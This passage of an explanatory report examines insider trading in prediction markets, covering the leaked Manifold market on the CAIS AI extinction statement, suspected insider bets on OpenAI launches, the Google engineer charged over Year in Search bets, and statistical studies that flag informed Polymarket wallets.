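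Manifold argued that deleting the market would have drawn even more attention, because it had never deleted one before. But when the company posted its account on the forum LessWrong, someone with moderator powers on Manifold commented that the site probably had deleted markets, though only for breaking its guidelines. The moderator also recalled an earlier request from an employee of a big technology company, who had opened a market on whether the company would do something that companies often do and whose boss wanted it gone. The moderator unlisted it and told the employee to resolve it as N/A, which cancels every bet and returns the mana.

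Another LessWrong reader thought that Manifold should never delete a market for any reason connected with its subject. Careful observers could infer a lot even from a deletion on an unrelated pretext, and it might alert less careful ones to the secret. The reader advised people with secrets to behave exactly as they would if they knew nothing, or to stay out of prediction markets altogether, starting long before they have anything to hide, because a change in behaviour would give them away. Firstuserhere had made such a change by suddenly going silent after commenting freely. A third reader pointed out that keeping up the pretence can be expensive, since it means placing bets you know will lose.

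CAIS would probably have been better off if Quinesweeper had done nothing. Three days in, the market was thin, its creator was unknown, and many traders thought he was either guessing or cheating. But Hyperion's group started buying on the same day Quinesweeper wrote to Manifold, and their bets might have made the market popular anyway.

### Hendrycks's objection

Hendrycks thought the market had put the statement at unnecessary risk. CAIS needed time to sign people up and prepare for the press, and if the news had broken early, CAIS might have had no press release ready. He accepted that the market improved forecasts of whether a letter would appear. But he thought rushing the letter would have weakened it, as rushing a book would. He told Manifold that this "would have reduced epistemics overall", meaning that people would have understood less.

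The forecast had little value, because everyone would find out within days whether there was a letter, and probably no one outside CAIS would have done anything useful with a week's notice. The letter was meant to show the public that many leading AI scientists and executives took the risk of extinction seriously, which depended on a full list of names and good press coverage. By revealing the letter early, a market could jeopardize both, and so leave people less informed about AI even though they knew more about the letter.

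Manifold mostly agreed. It called the request reasonable and said that an early story could have reduced the statement's effect. It suggested that such markets might still be useful, because a low price might prompt someone to start writing a letter and anticipation might make an announcement bigger. But it conceded that the first benefit did not apply here, because the market's creator already knew a letter was coming, and that the second was weak for a site of Manifold's size. It still expected to keep refusing requests to delete markets for security reasons, because a market's net value becomes clear only after it resolves, if at all. It added that the team had not fully discussed the question.

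The harm that Hendrycks feared did not happen, as the statement made headlines on the day CAIS had chosen. This was partly luck. Google had mistakenly indexed the statement before its release, and the market gave people a reason to look for it, so a curious reader who searched hard enough could have found it.

Manifold was only partly responsible for the leak, since CAIS had shared the statement widely and somebody let Hyperion see it. One LessWrong reader asked whether the people who passed the information on had agreed to keep it confidential. The reader thought that anyone who had agreed was at fault if they traded on it or knowingly told someone who would. However, the older Manifold FAQ says that insider trading is "not only allowed, but encouraged", and gives the example of an employee betting on their employer's decision, subject to the company's rules on disclosure.

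Manifold also proposed questions it thought would have been more useful, such as which organisation would release the next AI statement and whether the statement would mention a particular topic. It said the first could help people coordinate without necessarily revealing anything sensitive. In May 2023, both would have been worse for CAIS than the question Quinesweeper asked, because the same insiders could have bet on them and a high enough price would have revealed who was behind the letter and what was in it.

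### What leaked

The market leaked that a prominent statement on AI risk was probably coming, and probably soon. Manifold says several non-insiders worked this out one to two weeks ahead. But the market opened only ten days before the release, and the best-informed buyers arrived on the 23rd, so most of the non-insiders more likely worked it out a week or less ahead. Jack is the only one whose reasoning is on record, and his estimates were for the day before the release.

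Outsiders could learn much less from the price alone than from the trades. On the eve of an event that several traders knew was scheduled, the price implied a probability only slightly above 50%. To become as confident as Jack was that insiders were involved, someone had to look at who was buying, at what prices and in which of the three markets. Knowing the traders also helped. Hyperion said it was obvious early on that some of the Yes buyers worked in AI and that the No buyers mostly did not.

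Hyperion had seen the letter, the date and the names, but betting could express only confidence that a statement would appear by a deadline. The market did not reveal the exact day, the organisation, the wording or the signers. The names were the most important part. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Dario Amodei and executives from Microsoft and Google, and noted that the leaders of Meta had not signed. The March letter had few signatures from the leading labs. Hendrycks told Roose that the new one was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. Nobody could have learned from the market what the heads of the labs were prepared to say about the danger of their own products, which was a real secret about AI safety.

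### How far play money limits the lesson

The insiders stood to gain almost no money. People could buy mana at 100 to the dollar but could turn it back into money only as a donation to charity. Some users did spend money on mana. Manifold (2023) told its investors that it had sold $142,000 of it to over 1,700 customers in a year, or roughly $80 each. But even Mira's stake, which was enormous for this market, was worth about as much as a laptop.

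This case shows that people will leak a secret for points and for fun. Hyperion claimed that insiders trade heavily in many of Manifold's AI markets, but gave no other examples. Real money would give insiders a stronger motive to bet, but also much more to lose. Hyperion, Firstuserhere and Grace all talked about their trades within days, on a platform whose rules encouraged such trades. An employee who had made thousands of dollars from an employer's secret would be unwise to talk about it, and would have good reason to trade through an account that nobody could connect with them. Observers would then be unable to recognise the buyers, which was the most helpful clue in this case.

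Informed purchases should also stand out more when traders bet real dollars, because fewer people will buy Yes to join in a joke.

Higher stakes do not guarantee a leak, either. *Forecasting newsletter #6/2025* (2025) noted that Polymarket gave Robert Prevost a 0.3% chance of becoming pope minutes before he did. The cardinals who elected him were isolated from the outside world, whereas the draft of the CAIS statement had been circulating at several AI labs, and some of its readers liked to bet.

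The biggest difference may be that Kalshi and Polymarket would probably never have listed a contract on the letter, because few outsiders had thought of it. Without a contract, there would have been no price for Quinesweeper's secret to affect.

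## Bets on OpenAI's launches and leadership

Prediction markets offer contracts on OpenAI's launches, many for real money, and the company has fired at least one employee for exploiting them. It confirmed the dismissal in February 2026, after Wired learned of it. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes Wired's report at length. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of applications, had told staff in a message that the employee "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets", and gave Polymarket as an example.

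OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders don't know which secret the employee used, how much money was involved or whether the price moved. Simo's wording would also cover someone who tipped off a friend, although Wired described an investigation into the employee's own activity on the platforms.

Kalshi revealed much more about a similar case that month than OpenAI did. Fortune (2026) reported that the exchange had caught a video editor for the YouTuber MrBeast trading about $4,000 on contracts about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi identified the editor's employer, suspended the editor for two years and imposed a $20,000 fine. An outsider can work out roughly what leaked from those details, whereas OpenAI's statement establishes only that a leak, or an attempt to profit from one, took place.

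### Sixty suspicious wallets

Wired also published an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data company, which suggested that the employee was not the only insider trading on OpenAI. The company flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets, going back to March 2023, as suspected insider trades, based on factors including the age of each account, its trading history and the size of the bet. The suspicious trades concerned the release dates of products such as the video generator Sora, GPT-5 and OpenAI's web browser, and whether Sam Altman would remain chief executive.

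In November 2023, two days after OpenAI's board removed Altman, someone used a new wallet to bet that he would return, made over $16,000 when he did, and never bet with it again. An insider might well behave like this, but newspapers were already reporting talks about his return that weekend, so an outsider who believed them could have made the same bet. Any inside information could have come from an investor, a lawyer or a director as easily as from an employee.

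Unusual Whales reported that in the 40 hours before OpenAI's browser launched, 13 wallets with no trading history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, an average of about $24,000 each. Matt Saincome, who runs Unusual Whales, told Wired that "the tell is the clustering".

### What the browser bets gave away

The browser was ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI launched on 21 October 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025) reported. By then the public knew almost everything about the plan except the date. Kalshi (2025) noted in its account of the betting that Reuters had reported in July that OpenAI was preparing a browser. BGR's *Will OpenAI Launch Its ChatGPT Browser At DevDay 2025?* (2025) gave a possible code name, "Aura", and discussed whether the browser would appear at a developer conference on 6 October. The idea came from Tibor Blaho, an X user who had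 been studying unreleased features in ChatGPT's web version.

Some bettors had expected the browser sooner. Polymarket contracts on a launch by the end of July and by the end of August attracted 721 and 788 traders respectively, according to Struct, but OpenAI released no browser by either date.

The price record is incomplete. Polyguana's *OpenAI browser in 2025?*, an archived record of a Polymarket contract on whether OpenAI would launch a browser by the end of 2025, has only three prices. A tiny play-money market on Manifold, *OpenAI launches browser in 2025?*, adds two more, and Kalshi described its own prices only in general terms.

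| Date (2025) | Platform | Implied probability of a browser in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Polymarket | 48.5% |
| Most of October | Kalshi | above 80% |
| 14 October | Manifold | 60% |
| 18 October | Manifold | 58% |
| 20 October, about a day before settlement | Polymarket | 71% |
| 21 October, after OpenAI's teaser | Kalshi | 99% |

OpenAI scheduled its launch livestream for 10 am in California on the 21st, so the 40 hours began at about 6 pm on the 19th. The 71% price on Polymarket was therefore recorded well after the new wallets had started appearing. A launch by the end of October would also have been a launch in 2025, so the contract with the October deadline should not have been trading above 71% either. Anyone who looked only at the price would have thought a launch fairly likely that year, but would have had no reason to expect one the next day.

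Either most of the suspicious money arrived later, or other traders sold to the new wallets without raising the price much, as happened with the AI extinction statement.

Kalshi's price for a launch by 31 December jumped to 99% after OpenAI had posted a teaser on X showing browser tabs and the time of a livestream. Kalshi's article presented the 99% price as confirmation of "what the market had already decided", but the earlier price, above 80%, did not indicate a date in October.

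Someone who monitored new wallets could have done better, with up to 40 hours' notice. That is too little time for a rival browser maker to build much, but an investor who trusted the wallets could have sold Alphabet shares before they fell by about 3% on the news. The risk was that the 13 newcomers were just guessing.

### GPT-5.2 and a date that was already in the newspapers

The Information reported that four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release GPT-5.2 by 13 December. They placed their bets in the week or so before the launch on 11 December. By then, anyone who read the technology press had good reason to make the same bet.

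iClarified's *OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red' [Report]* (2025), posted on 5 December, cited a report by The Verge that OpenAI was aiming to launch GPT-5.2 on 9 December. The company had planned to release the model later in the month, but Altman declared a "code red" after Google released Gemini 3. The Verge (2025) warned that OpenAI often moves its launches because of development problems, server capacity or rivals' announcements, and that this one could come slightly after the 9th. TechRadar's *OpenAI races Gemini 3 to the top with GPT‑5.2 drop this week* repeated the date in the week of the launch.

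Someone who believed The Verge's date of 9 December and allowed four days for delays would have bet on the 13th. People who took the date literally lost, because the contract for a release by 9 December resolved to No. According to Struct, 1,184 traders exchanged $737,000 on that contract. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported the launch two days later.

An employee who knew the model was coming on the 11th could have made a bolder bet on that exact day. Polymarket also had a contract for each day, and the one for the 11th would normally have been cheaper than one that paid out on any day up to the 13th. Buying the later deadline would make sense for an insider worried about a last-minute delay, but it would also make sense for an outsider, so the four accounts' choice of contract is weak evidence of who owned them.

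Accrue recorded only $35,000 in trading on the contract for the 9th and $45,000 for the 10th, compared with the $9.2 million on the contract for the 11th. The difference could reflect leaked information, but it could also reflect trading after the release. Polyguana dates the settlement of the contract for the 11th to 16 December, which left five days when people could have traded millions of dollars in it already knowing the outcome. Such trading is common because a share bought at 99.9 cents still pays a dollar.

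The contracts for individual days can't have given much warning. The earliest was for 8 December and attracted only $437, so Polymarket probably opened the set around then, three days before the launch. The total bet on a contract doesn't show when its price moved, so someone would have to check the blockchain record to find out whether the market leaked the true date. The evidence would be a rise in the price for the 11th before OpenAI's announcement, especially while the press still expected the launch on the 9th.

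Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reported that in April 2026 Polymarket's odds of GPT-5.5 arriving by 23 April rose from 64% to 93% in a week, after a leak from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Traders could have been reacting to what had appeared in that public product, but someone who saw only the price might have suspected that an employee was involved.

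### Weaknesses in the wallet evidence

Unusual Whales knew how each event had turned out when it flagged the wallets, and Wired did not report how many similar wallets lost. Everyone who bought Yes on the browser in those 40 hours won, so any similar wallets that lost would be new ones that bought No, or that bought Yes before the July and August deadlines. A dozen new wallets betting heavily on a launch in late August would have looked just like the October group until the deadline passed, and nobody would have had a reason to write about them afterwards.

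Wired's report also doesn't say how many new wallets place large bets in an ordinary 40 hours. If they arrive independently of one another, the chance of seeing 13 or more is about 1 in 60,000 when the usual number is three, but about 1 in 5 when it is ten, in which case the cluster is almost no evidence of anything unusual. In practice, a rumour or a news story brings in many new bettors at once, so clusters are more common than this calculation suggests.

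The 40 hours also include the morning of the launch. A newcomer who saw OpenAI's teaser, opened an account and bought Yes before the livestream would count as one of the suspicious wallets, despite having used only public information. Forty hours is also an unusual window to choose in advance. If Unusual Whales chose it because the earliest of the 13 wallets appeared about then, the cluster will look tighter than it would in a window fixed beforehand.

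The significance of the total staked depends on the share price, which Wired's report does not give. At 71 cents a share, $309,486 would have won about $126,000. At 99.7 cents, it would have won about $930. People do make large bets for such small returns. On a related contract for a launch by 24 October, Struct lists one trader who bought 40,000 Yes shares at 99.7 cents, staking almost $39,900 to win $120. A trader could make that bet without inside information if they were confident that Polymarket would pay out.

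The report also does not identify which browser contract the wallets used. Accrue's *OpenAI browser by October 31?* shows $5.5 million in trades on the 31 October contract, and $309,486 would be less than 6% of that. It would have been most of the $365,000 traded on the 24 October contract, where other traders would have had a much better chance of noticing it.

A search for young accounts with little history will find wallets that seem to have been opened for one sure bet and then abandoned, whoever owns them. The flagged wallets fit that pattern, averaging only 1.3 flagged positions each. A regular trader might also open a new wallet for privacy, and one person can open 13 wallets.

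The best test would be to check the method against a known insider. OpenAI knows of one, but it has not published the employee's wallet, so nobody outside the company can tell whether Unusual Whales flagged it. Unusual Whales also sells trading data and benefits when people believe that suspicious trades are everywhere. Saincome told Wired that this was "happening all over the place", a much broader claim than 60 wallets can support. (Researchers have since run statistical tests on wallets across the whole of Polymarket, which avoid some of these problems.)

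The browser cluster is still suspicious. Its thirteen new accounts bet an average of $24,000 each, which is a lot for a question about a web browser, and the dismissal shows that at least one person at OpenAI was willing to misuse confidential information in this way. It is reasonable to suspect insider trading in some of the wallets, but the evidence is too weak to say which ones, or to treat 60 as an estimate of the number of insiders.

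### Dates and jobs, but no known safety secrets

The bets that Wired and The Information described could have exposed when OpenAI would launch a product and whether Altman would get his job back. None concerned a model's capabilities or safety.

A launch date gives some indirect information about a model, since a lab is unlikely to release one that does not work. But a change of date need not reflect the model's quality or safety. For example, OpenAI brought forward the launch of GPT-5.2 because of competition from Google.

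The bet on Altman was more closely related to safety, because many people suspected that a disagreement about safety had led to his removal. The board said publicly that he had not been consistently candid with it, but gave few details. The contract's payout depended only on whether he returned, so even a perfectly informed trader could reveal only that by betting. The board's reasons mattered more to anyone worried about how OpenAI was run, but they affected the payout only by affecting whether he returned.

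Leaks to journalists revealed more than the bets did. The Verge's sources disclosed GPT-5.2's planned release date, the reason OpenAI was hurrying, and the model's purpose, which was to close the gap with Gemini 3. They also described internal tests. A trader with the same knowledge could have revealed only the date by betting on a launch contract.

The dismissed employee may still have traded on something more important. Polyguana lists a contract on whether OpenAI would have the top AI model on 31 December 2025, which drew $2.8 million and resolved to No. Such contracts are usually a poor bet for an insider, who can't see rivals' unreleased models. But Gemini 3 was already public that December, so someone who had seen GPT-5.2's internal scores could have compared the two models before other traders could. Nothing published links the employee to this contract or any other.

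### Staff rules and later cases

OpenAI spokesperson Kayla Wood told Wired that the company forbids staff to use confidential information "for personal gain, including in prediction markets". The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were making sure their existing bans on trading stocks with confidential information also covered prediction markets.

Companies could not count on prediction markets to discourage insider bets. Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, said in 2025 that it was "cool" that the site gave people a financial incentive to divulge information, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. Polymarket changed its position in late March 2026. Its new rules forbid trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by anyone able to influence the outcome (Fortune, 2026). Read literally,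 the last rule would stop a manager who sets a launch date from betting on it, but a colleague who only knows the date would be barred only if the bet broke one of the other two rules.

Few large companies had published their own rules by then. Bloomberg Government's *Prediction Market Bets Amplify Rumor-Fueled Risks for Companies* found a handful of S&P 500 companies that had disclosed bans on insider trading in prediction markets, including GoDaddy and US Bancorp. Some others were waiting for clearer regulation. In November, AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) covered a filing in which Apple restricted bets by its employees and contractors. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb warned public companies that staff bets can be illegal even when no shares change hands, and can signal to the market that information is leaking.

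The best-known later cases involved other employers. In June, Hively (2026) reported in *FBI Claims Google Employee Won Over $1M On Polymarket Bets* that US prosecutors had charged a Google employee who had allegedly used company data to win over $1 million on Polymarket. That September, Parisi described the problem for personnel managers in *As prediction markets gain popularity, HR can help dodge risky bets*, using Google and the accounting firm KPMG as examples. Anthropic's staff have also had plenty of opportunity to place such bets. Struct lists a contract on whether the company would release a Claude Mythos model by 9 June 2026, which drew $1.21 million, more than the comparable GPT-5.2 contract for 9 December.

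A rule against using confidential information is hard to apply when the same information is also in the news. An OpenAI employee who bet that GPT-5.2 would arrive by 13 December could have cited The Verge's article as the reason, and the company would have had to show that the employee relied on something else. If the company banned all bets on its own products, it would need to prove only that the employee placed the bet, though it would still have to connect a pseudonymous wallet to that employee.

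## A Google engineer's bets on internal Google data

Outsiders who suspected insider trading on OpenAI could see the bets but didn't know what information the bettors had. In a case against a Google engineer, US prosecutors claim to know both when he opened the company's internal data and when he traded.

On 27 May 2026, prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint charging Michele Spagnuolo, an Italian citizen living in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued him the same day. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* that he ran a Polymarket account called AlphaRaccoon. Between 15 October and 4 December 2025, the account risked $2,754,092 on contracts related to Google's data and made about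 $1.2 million.

After his arrest in New York, Spagnuolo entered no plea at his first court appearance, and the judge released him on a $2.25 million bond, according to Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* (2026). Google put him on leave, and he had left the company by a July hearing covered in Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. His lawyers told the judge they were considering several defences. The account of his conduct below is the government's, and no court had tested it by the July hearing.

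### From Kendrick Lamar to d4vd

Every December, Google publishes Year in Search, a set of lists that includes the year's top trending people. Around October 2025, Polymarket began offering contracts on who would come first and who would make the top five. According to Jones in *Singer d4vd has been named the top trending person on Google*, the lists seem to rank people by how sharply searches for them rose, not by total searches. A bettor who missed this would have overrated the chances of people who are in the news every year, such as Donald Trump.

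Morrison Foerster's *DOJ and CFTC Bring Parallel Insider Trading Actions* gives the most exact timeline. Spagnuolo allegedly opened the confidential 2025 data around 15 October, and AlphaRaccoon began betting the next day. The account initially bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would come first. On 27 November, Spagnuolo allegedly checked the data again and saw that the singer d4vd had overtaken Lamar. About three hours later, the account bet on d4vd.

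| Date (2025) | First place in Google's data, as alleged | AlphaRaccoon's bet | Price of d4vd to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 October | Lamar | Lamar to come first | not reported |
| 27 November | d4vd | d4vd to come first | barely above zero |
| 29 November | d4vd | not reported | 0.2 cents |
| 4 December | d4vd (published) | Holds d4vd shares bought at about 5 cents on average | pays $1 |

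Two days after the alleged switch, and five days before Google published the list, the market price still did not reflect Google's data. It implied a 0.2% chance for d4vd, according to Squiffs in *Polymarket Users Suspect Insider Trading After Google Trend Markets Crown Surprise Winner*.

AlphaRaccoon can't have bought many of its shares at 0.2 cents. Jones reported that its position of about $10,600 on d4vd became worth more than $200,000, so it must have paid about 5 cents a share on average. At 0.2 cents, the same money would have paid out $5.3 million. Perhaps the account's first order used up the cheapest offers and the price then fell back, or it bought more shares at higher prices after 29 November. *The Data Behind the Google Polymarket Insider* points out that anyone could find out which from the blockchain record. Even a price of 5 cents implied only a 1-in-20 chance for the eventual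 winner.

The price moved much less than in Kyle's model, where a lone insider's trading takes it halfway to the true value on average.

The early bet on Lamar shows that inside information can turn out to be wrong. Google's data in October identified the leader at the time, with weeks of searches still to come. Anyone who copied the bet and held it lost.

### The bets against famous people

Most of AlphaRaccoon's money went on bets that particular people would not win. *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026) quotes four of these bets from the complaint. The table below adds the d4vd bet for comparison, and its last column is calculated from the stakes and average prices.

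| Bet | Stake | Average price | Profit if it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianca Censori not first | $937,688 | 85 cents | $165,000 |
| Pope Leo XIV not first | $613,587 | 56 cents | $482,000 |
| Donald Trump not first | $509,149 | 90 cents | $57,000 |
| Donald Trump not in the top five | $171,612 | 66 cents | $88,000 |
| d4vd first | about $10,600 | about 5 cents | about $200,000 |

These five bets would account for about $1 million of the alleged $1.2 million profit. (The complaint gives "implied probabilities", which could in principle mean the chance that Censori would come first. But then a No share would have cost 15 cents, and the Censori bet alone would have made over $5 million.)

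Prosecutors say the account bet on outcomes that were unlikely according to market prices. That was true of d4vd, but prices implied that all four bets against famous people would probably win, and those four bets made up 81% of the money.

The most profitable bet was against the pope. AlphaRaccoon, who allegedly knew the pope was not leading, spent over $600,000 on about 1.1 million No shares. The average price was 56 cents, which implied that the pope had roughly a 44% chance. Other traders must have been confident enough in the pope to take the other side. They were probably much easier to find than people willing to sell d4vd shares at 5 cents, who had to risk 95 cents to win 5.

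Gizmodo reported that AlphaRaccoon was right on 22 of 23 Google contracts, but this record is less remarkable than it sounds. Many of the bets were on favourites, and knowing that d4vd came first was enough to win every bet against the other candidates for first place. An outsider who guessed d4vd and bet against all his rivals would have had an excellent record too. An outsider could even have had a reason to pick him, since he was in the news as a reported suspect in the death of a teenage girl.

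The timing is much stronger evidence. An outsider might have switched from Lamar to d4vd in late November, but probably not within three hours of Spagnuolo opening the file.

Anyone who read the wallet's trades could have learned much more than from the price alone. A large bet against the pope shows only that somebody doubts he will win, but the same wallet's bets against Trump and Censori, together with its bet on d4vd, suggested that d4vd would win. Observers may have had little time to notice, though. Dubach writes in *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* that the account received a $3 million deposit on 3 December, the day before the results. If so, it probably placed most of its large bets in the final day or so.

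### How observers spotted the account

AlphaRaccoon's trades leaked information to at least some people before Google released the results. *DOJ charges Google staffer over Polymarket trades netting $1.2 million* (Allyn, 2026) reports that users of the chat service Discord were by then pointing to the account's large bets. One wrote that "AlphaRaccoon has alpha", using traders' slang for an edge. Another had asked how to bet on the market and got the reply "Check AlphaRaccoon account".

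The wider public heard about the account on 4 December. Google accidentally put the results online five or six hours early and then took them down, according to *Google Engineer Charged In Polymarket Insider Trading Case* (Edelstein, 2026). Haeju Jeong, a blockchain engineer who trades on Polymarket, posted the account's record on X and called its owner a Google insider. Polymarket used one of its own accounts to advertise the profit and ask, "Who is AlphaRaccoon?" Edelstein (2025) noted the same day that Polymarket's rules did not cover this kind of behaviour.

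The name AlphaRaccoon then disappeared from the account. Jones was already calling the account 0xafEe on the day of the results, and Notariya (2025) gave both names the next day. Prosecutors allege that Spagnuolo removed the username to hide his identity after people on Discord and X began to speculate about it.

Changing the account's name did little to hide it, because the trades remained attached to the same wallet. Dubach says an AI system from the company Compound AI later singled out the account again under its new name.

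Connecting the wallet to a person was harder. After the contracts paid out, AlphaRaccoon allegedly moved about $5 million in cryptocurrency to a second wallet, then through several swaps and a privacy service. But in November, about $149,980 had already gone from that second wallet, through a swapping service, to a payment account Spagnuolo had opened with his Italian identity card. Edelstein found that Spagnuolo's LinkedIn profile credits him with creating BitIodine, an early open-source tool for tracing Bitcoin transactions.

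Amateurs online spotted the suspicious bets before the authorities did. According to Morrison Foerster, the CFTC acknowledges in its complaint that this online speculation informed the government's investigation. The bets were unusually easy to spot, though, because a single account had wagered millions of dollars on lists that Google itself compiled.

### A confidential tool open to every employee

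The internal tool displayed a red banner that included the words "Google Confidential", and Spagnuolo had certified that he understood the company's confidentiality policies. It is less clear how many people could see the data. An FBI official said Spagnuolo had abused "elevated access", while Google told reporters that he had viewed marketing material with "a tool available to all employees" (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges*).

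According to Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026), prosecutors also allege that Google restricted access to the results before their release because early disclosure could reduce its publicity and advertising revenue. If Google's description of the tool is right, the restriction applied only to people outside the company.

A banner tells employees that they must keep a secret, but it does nothing to reduce the number of people who could betray it. Suppose that n people can see a secret and each has a small, independent chance p of betting on it. The chance that at least one of them does is:

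1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each person who knows a secret has a 1 in 100,000 chance of betting on it, the chance that someone bets is about 0.15% when 150 people know and 78% when 150,000 do. The numbers are made up, and people who expect to get caught will be less likely to bet. But the example shows how a company whose employees are almost all honest can still expect a leak if it shows all of them something that other people are betting on.

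Wide access also makes a culprit harder to find. If thousands of employees open a file out of curiosity, the access log is of little use until investigators have a suspicious trade to compare it with. Debevoise advises companies to restrict and log access to data before its release, and to investigate unusual access close to the release date. These measures work better for data in a tool than for a launch date mentioned in a meeting, because there is no record of who heard it.

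At an AI lab, engineers, marketers and customer support staff may all need to prepare for a launch, but far fewer people need the details of a training method or an unpublished safety test. So the secrets with the busiest markets are probably also the ones that the most employees know.

The tool's openness could also help Spagnuolo's defence. In July 2025, an appeals court threw out the wire fraud conviction of a former executive of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, who had traded on advance knowledge of what its homepage would feature. Sidley's *Prediction Market “Insider Trading” Revisited* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, confidential information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the business. Sidley thinks prosecutors wrote the Spagnuolo complaint with this test in mind, which would explain why so much of it covers the commercial value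 of Year in Search. But a jury might doubt that the results were so valuable if any employee could look them up.

The commodities fraud charge does not require the information to be property, but the contracts must be swaps, a type of derivative that the CFTC regulates. Sidley thinks this may be harder to show for contracts on search rankings than for contracts on the removal of Venezuela's president, the subject of an earlier case, because his removal could affect oil prices. Spagnuolo's lawyers could also question whether US law applies to an Italian in Switzerland who traded on a partly offshore platform.

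Prosecutors might find it easier to bring a case over an AI launch. A new model is central to a lab's business, and its release can affect other companies' share prices, as the release of OpenAI's browser affected Alphabet's.

### The reported bets on Gemini 3

AlphaRaccoon reportedly also bet on when Google would launch Gemini 3. Gizmodo wrote in December 2025 that the account had made over $150,000 the previous month by picking the exact day. Dubach gives the same sum but says the account predicted the "launch window", which would have been easier to guess.

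The charges do not cover these winnings. In the passage Lee quotes, prosecutors count only about 25 Year in Search outcomes towards the $2,754,092 and attribute the $1.2 million profit to the same bets. The CFTC (2026) also says its civil case is about the official Year in Search list.

Prosecutors may have left out the Gemini bets because they found no sign of inside information, or because they could not prove he had any. For Year in Search, they could match each time he viewed the data with the trades that followed. An engineer can hear a launch date in conversation, and an outsider can guess it from rumours. Gizmodo also noted that the Gemini bet was far less of a long shot than the one on d4vd, which makes luck or good guesswork more plausible.

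The information Spagnuolo allegedly used came from a company that builds AI, but it was about celebrities and revealed nothing about Google's models. Even if somebody at Google placed the Gemini bets with inside knowledge, they could have exposed at most when the model would be released.

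## How much leaks across Polymarket, and who can read it

To find out how common suspicious trading like AlphaRaccoon's is, researchers have to search all of Polymarket's accounts, including those with similar bets that lost. In 2026, several groups did this using the platform's public trading record. They found many accounts whose owners seemed to know more than the rest of the market, but establishing where that knowledge came from is much harder.

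### Telling skill from luck

Roberto Gómez-Cram and three other finance researchers at London Business School and Yale studied the trading record for 2023 to 2025 in a working paper, *Prediction Market Accuracy: Crowd Wisdom or Informed Minority?* (2026). According to The Jerusalem Post, the data covered 1.72 million accounts, 98,906 events and about $13.76 billion in trades. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes how they tested each account:

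1. Record the profit that the account really made.
2. Keep the market, size, price and time of every trade, but toss a coin for each event. On tails, turn all the account's purchases in that event into sales, and its sales into purchases.
3. Work out the profit the account would then have made.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how often the random version did at least as well as the real one.

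If fewer than 5% of the random versions did as well, the researchers called the account a skilled winner. They tossed one coin per event because buying "Trump wins" and selling "Harris wins" is a single guess.

Suppose an account bet on five events and won every time. A random version matches its profit only if all five tosses leave the trades alone, which happens one time in 32, or about 3%, so the account passes. An account with four wins out of four can't pass, because one in 16 is about 6%. An employee who bets once on a launch date and never returns can't pass either, however much they knew. (The main analysis required at least ten events.)

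About 54,000 accounts, or 3.14%, made money and passed the test for skill. Another 29% made money without passing, and nearly all the rest lost money. The 3.14% is weak evidence of skill by itself, because about 5% of frequent traders who bet at random would also pass. Better evidence is that 44% of the accounts that passed on one set of events passed again on a separate set chosen at random. In studies of mutual funds, only about 10% of skilled managers keep that status.

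Gómez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that this small group generates most of the price discovery, meaning its trades move prices towards the right answer. Everyone else supplies most of the trading volume without making prices more accurate. Profit is a poor guide to who belongs to the group, since ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket* reports that only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill.

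These traders didn't necessarily have any secrets. Sports made up 42% of the markets, and a bettor who reads injury reports faster than everyone else would pass the test. An analyst who tracks large cryptocurrency transfers would also pass, as would a soldier who keeps betting on classified plans, and Nechepurenko points out that the test can't distinguish between them.

### Accounts that look like an insider's

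Gómez-Cram and his colleagues added a rule to catch people who bet only once. They flagged an account as a possible insider if its owner opened it within seven days before an event, traded at least $1,000 on that event and nothing else, made at least $1,000, and stopped trading once the event had resolved. The 1,950 flagged accounts made about $29 million in total, an average of about $15,000 each, but half of them made less than $2,800.

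As with the wallets flagged over OpenAI's launches, some of these accounts could belong to curious newcomers or to regular traders protecting their privacy. The rule would also have missed some insiders, such as AlphaRaccoon, which started betting on Google's lists seven weeks before they came out. The new wallets that bet on OpenAI's browser would fit the rule better, provided they never traded again.

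The rule did flag three accounts that bet on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged an army master sergeant, Gannon Van Dyke, with making about $409,881 on Polymarket from classified plans for that operation. One account's profit matched that figure to the dollar. This is only weak evidence that the rule works, because the researchers designed it with the Maduro accounts in mind.

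They also found that the flagged accounts' purchases strongly predicted how events turned out. This is largely because an account had to make a profit to be flagged. The purchases also predicted the next price change, but less strongly. However, the flagged accounts' trading volume did not significantly reduce pricing errors, so anyone relying on prices would have missed much of what these accounts seemed to know.

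Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, cast a much wider net. They scored each pairing of a wallet with a market, because a person may be an insider on one question and a guesser on the next. The score combined five signals:

- the bet was large compared with other people's bets in that market
- it was large compared with the same wallet's other bets
- it was profitable
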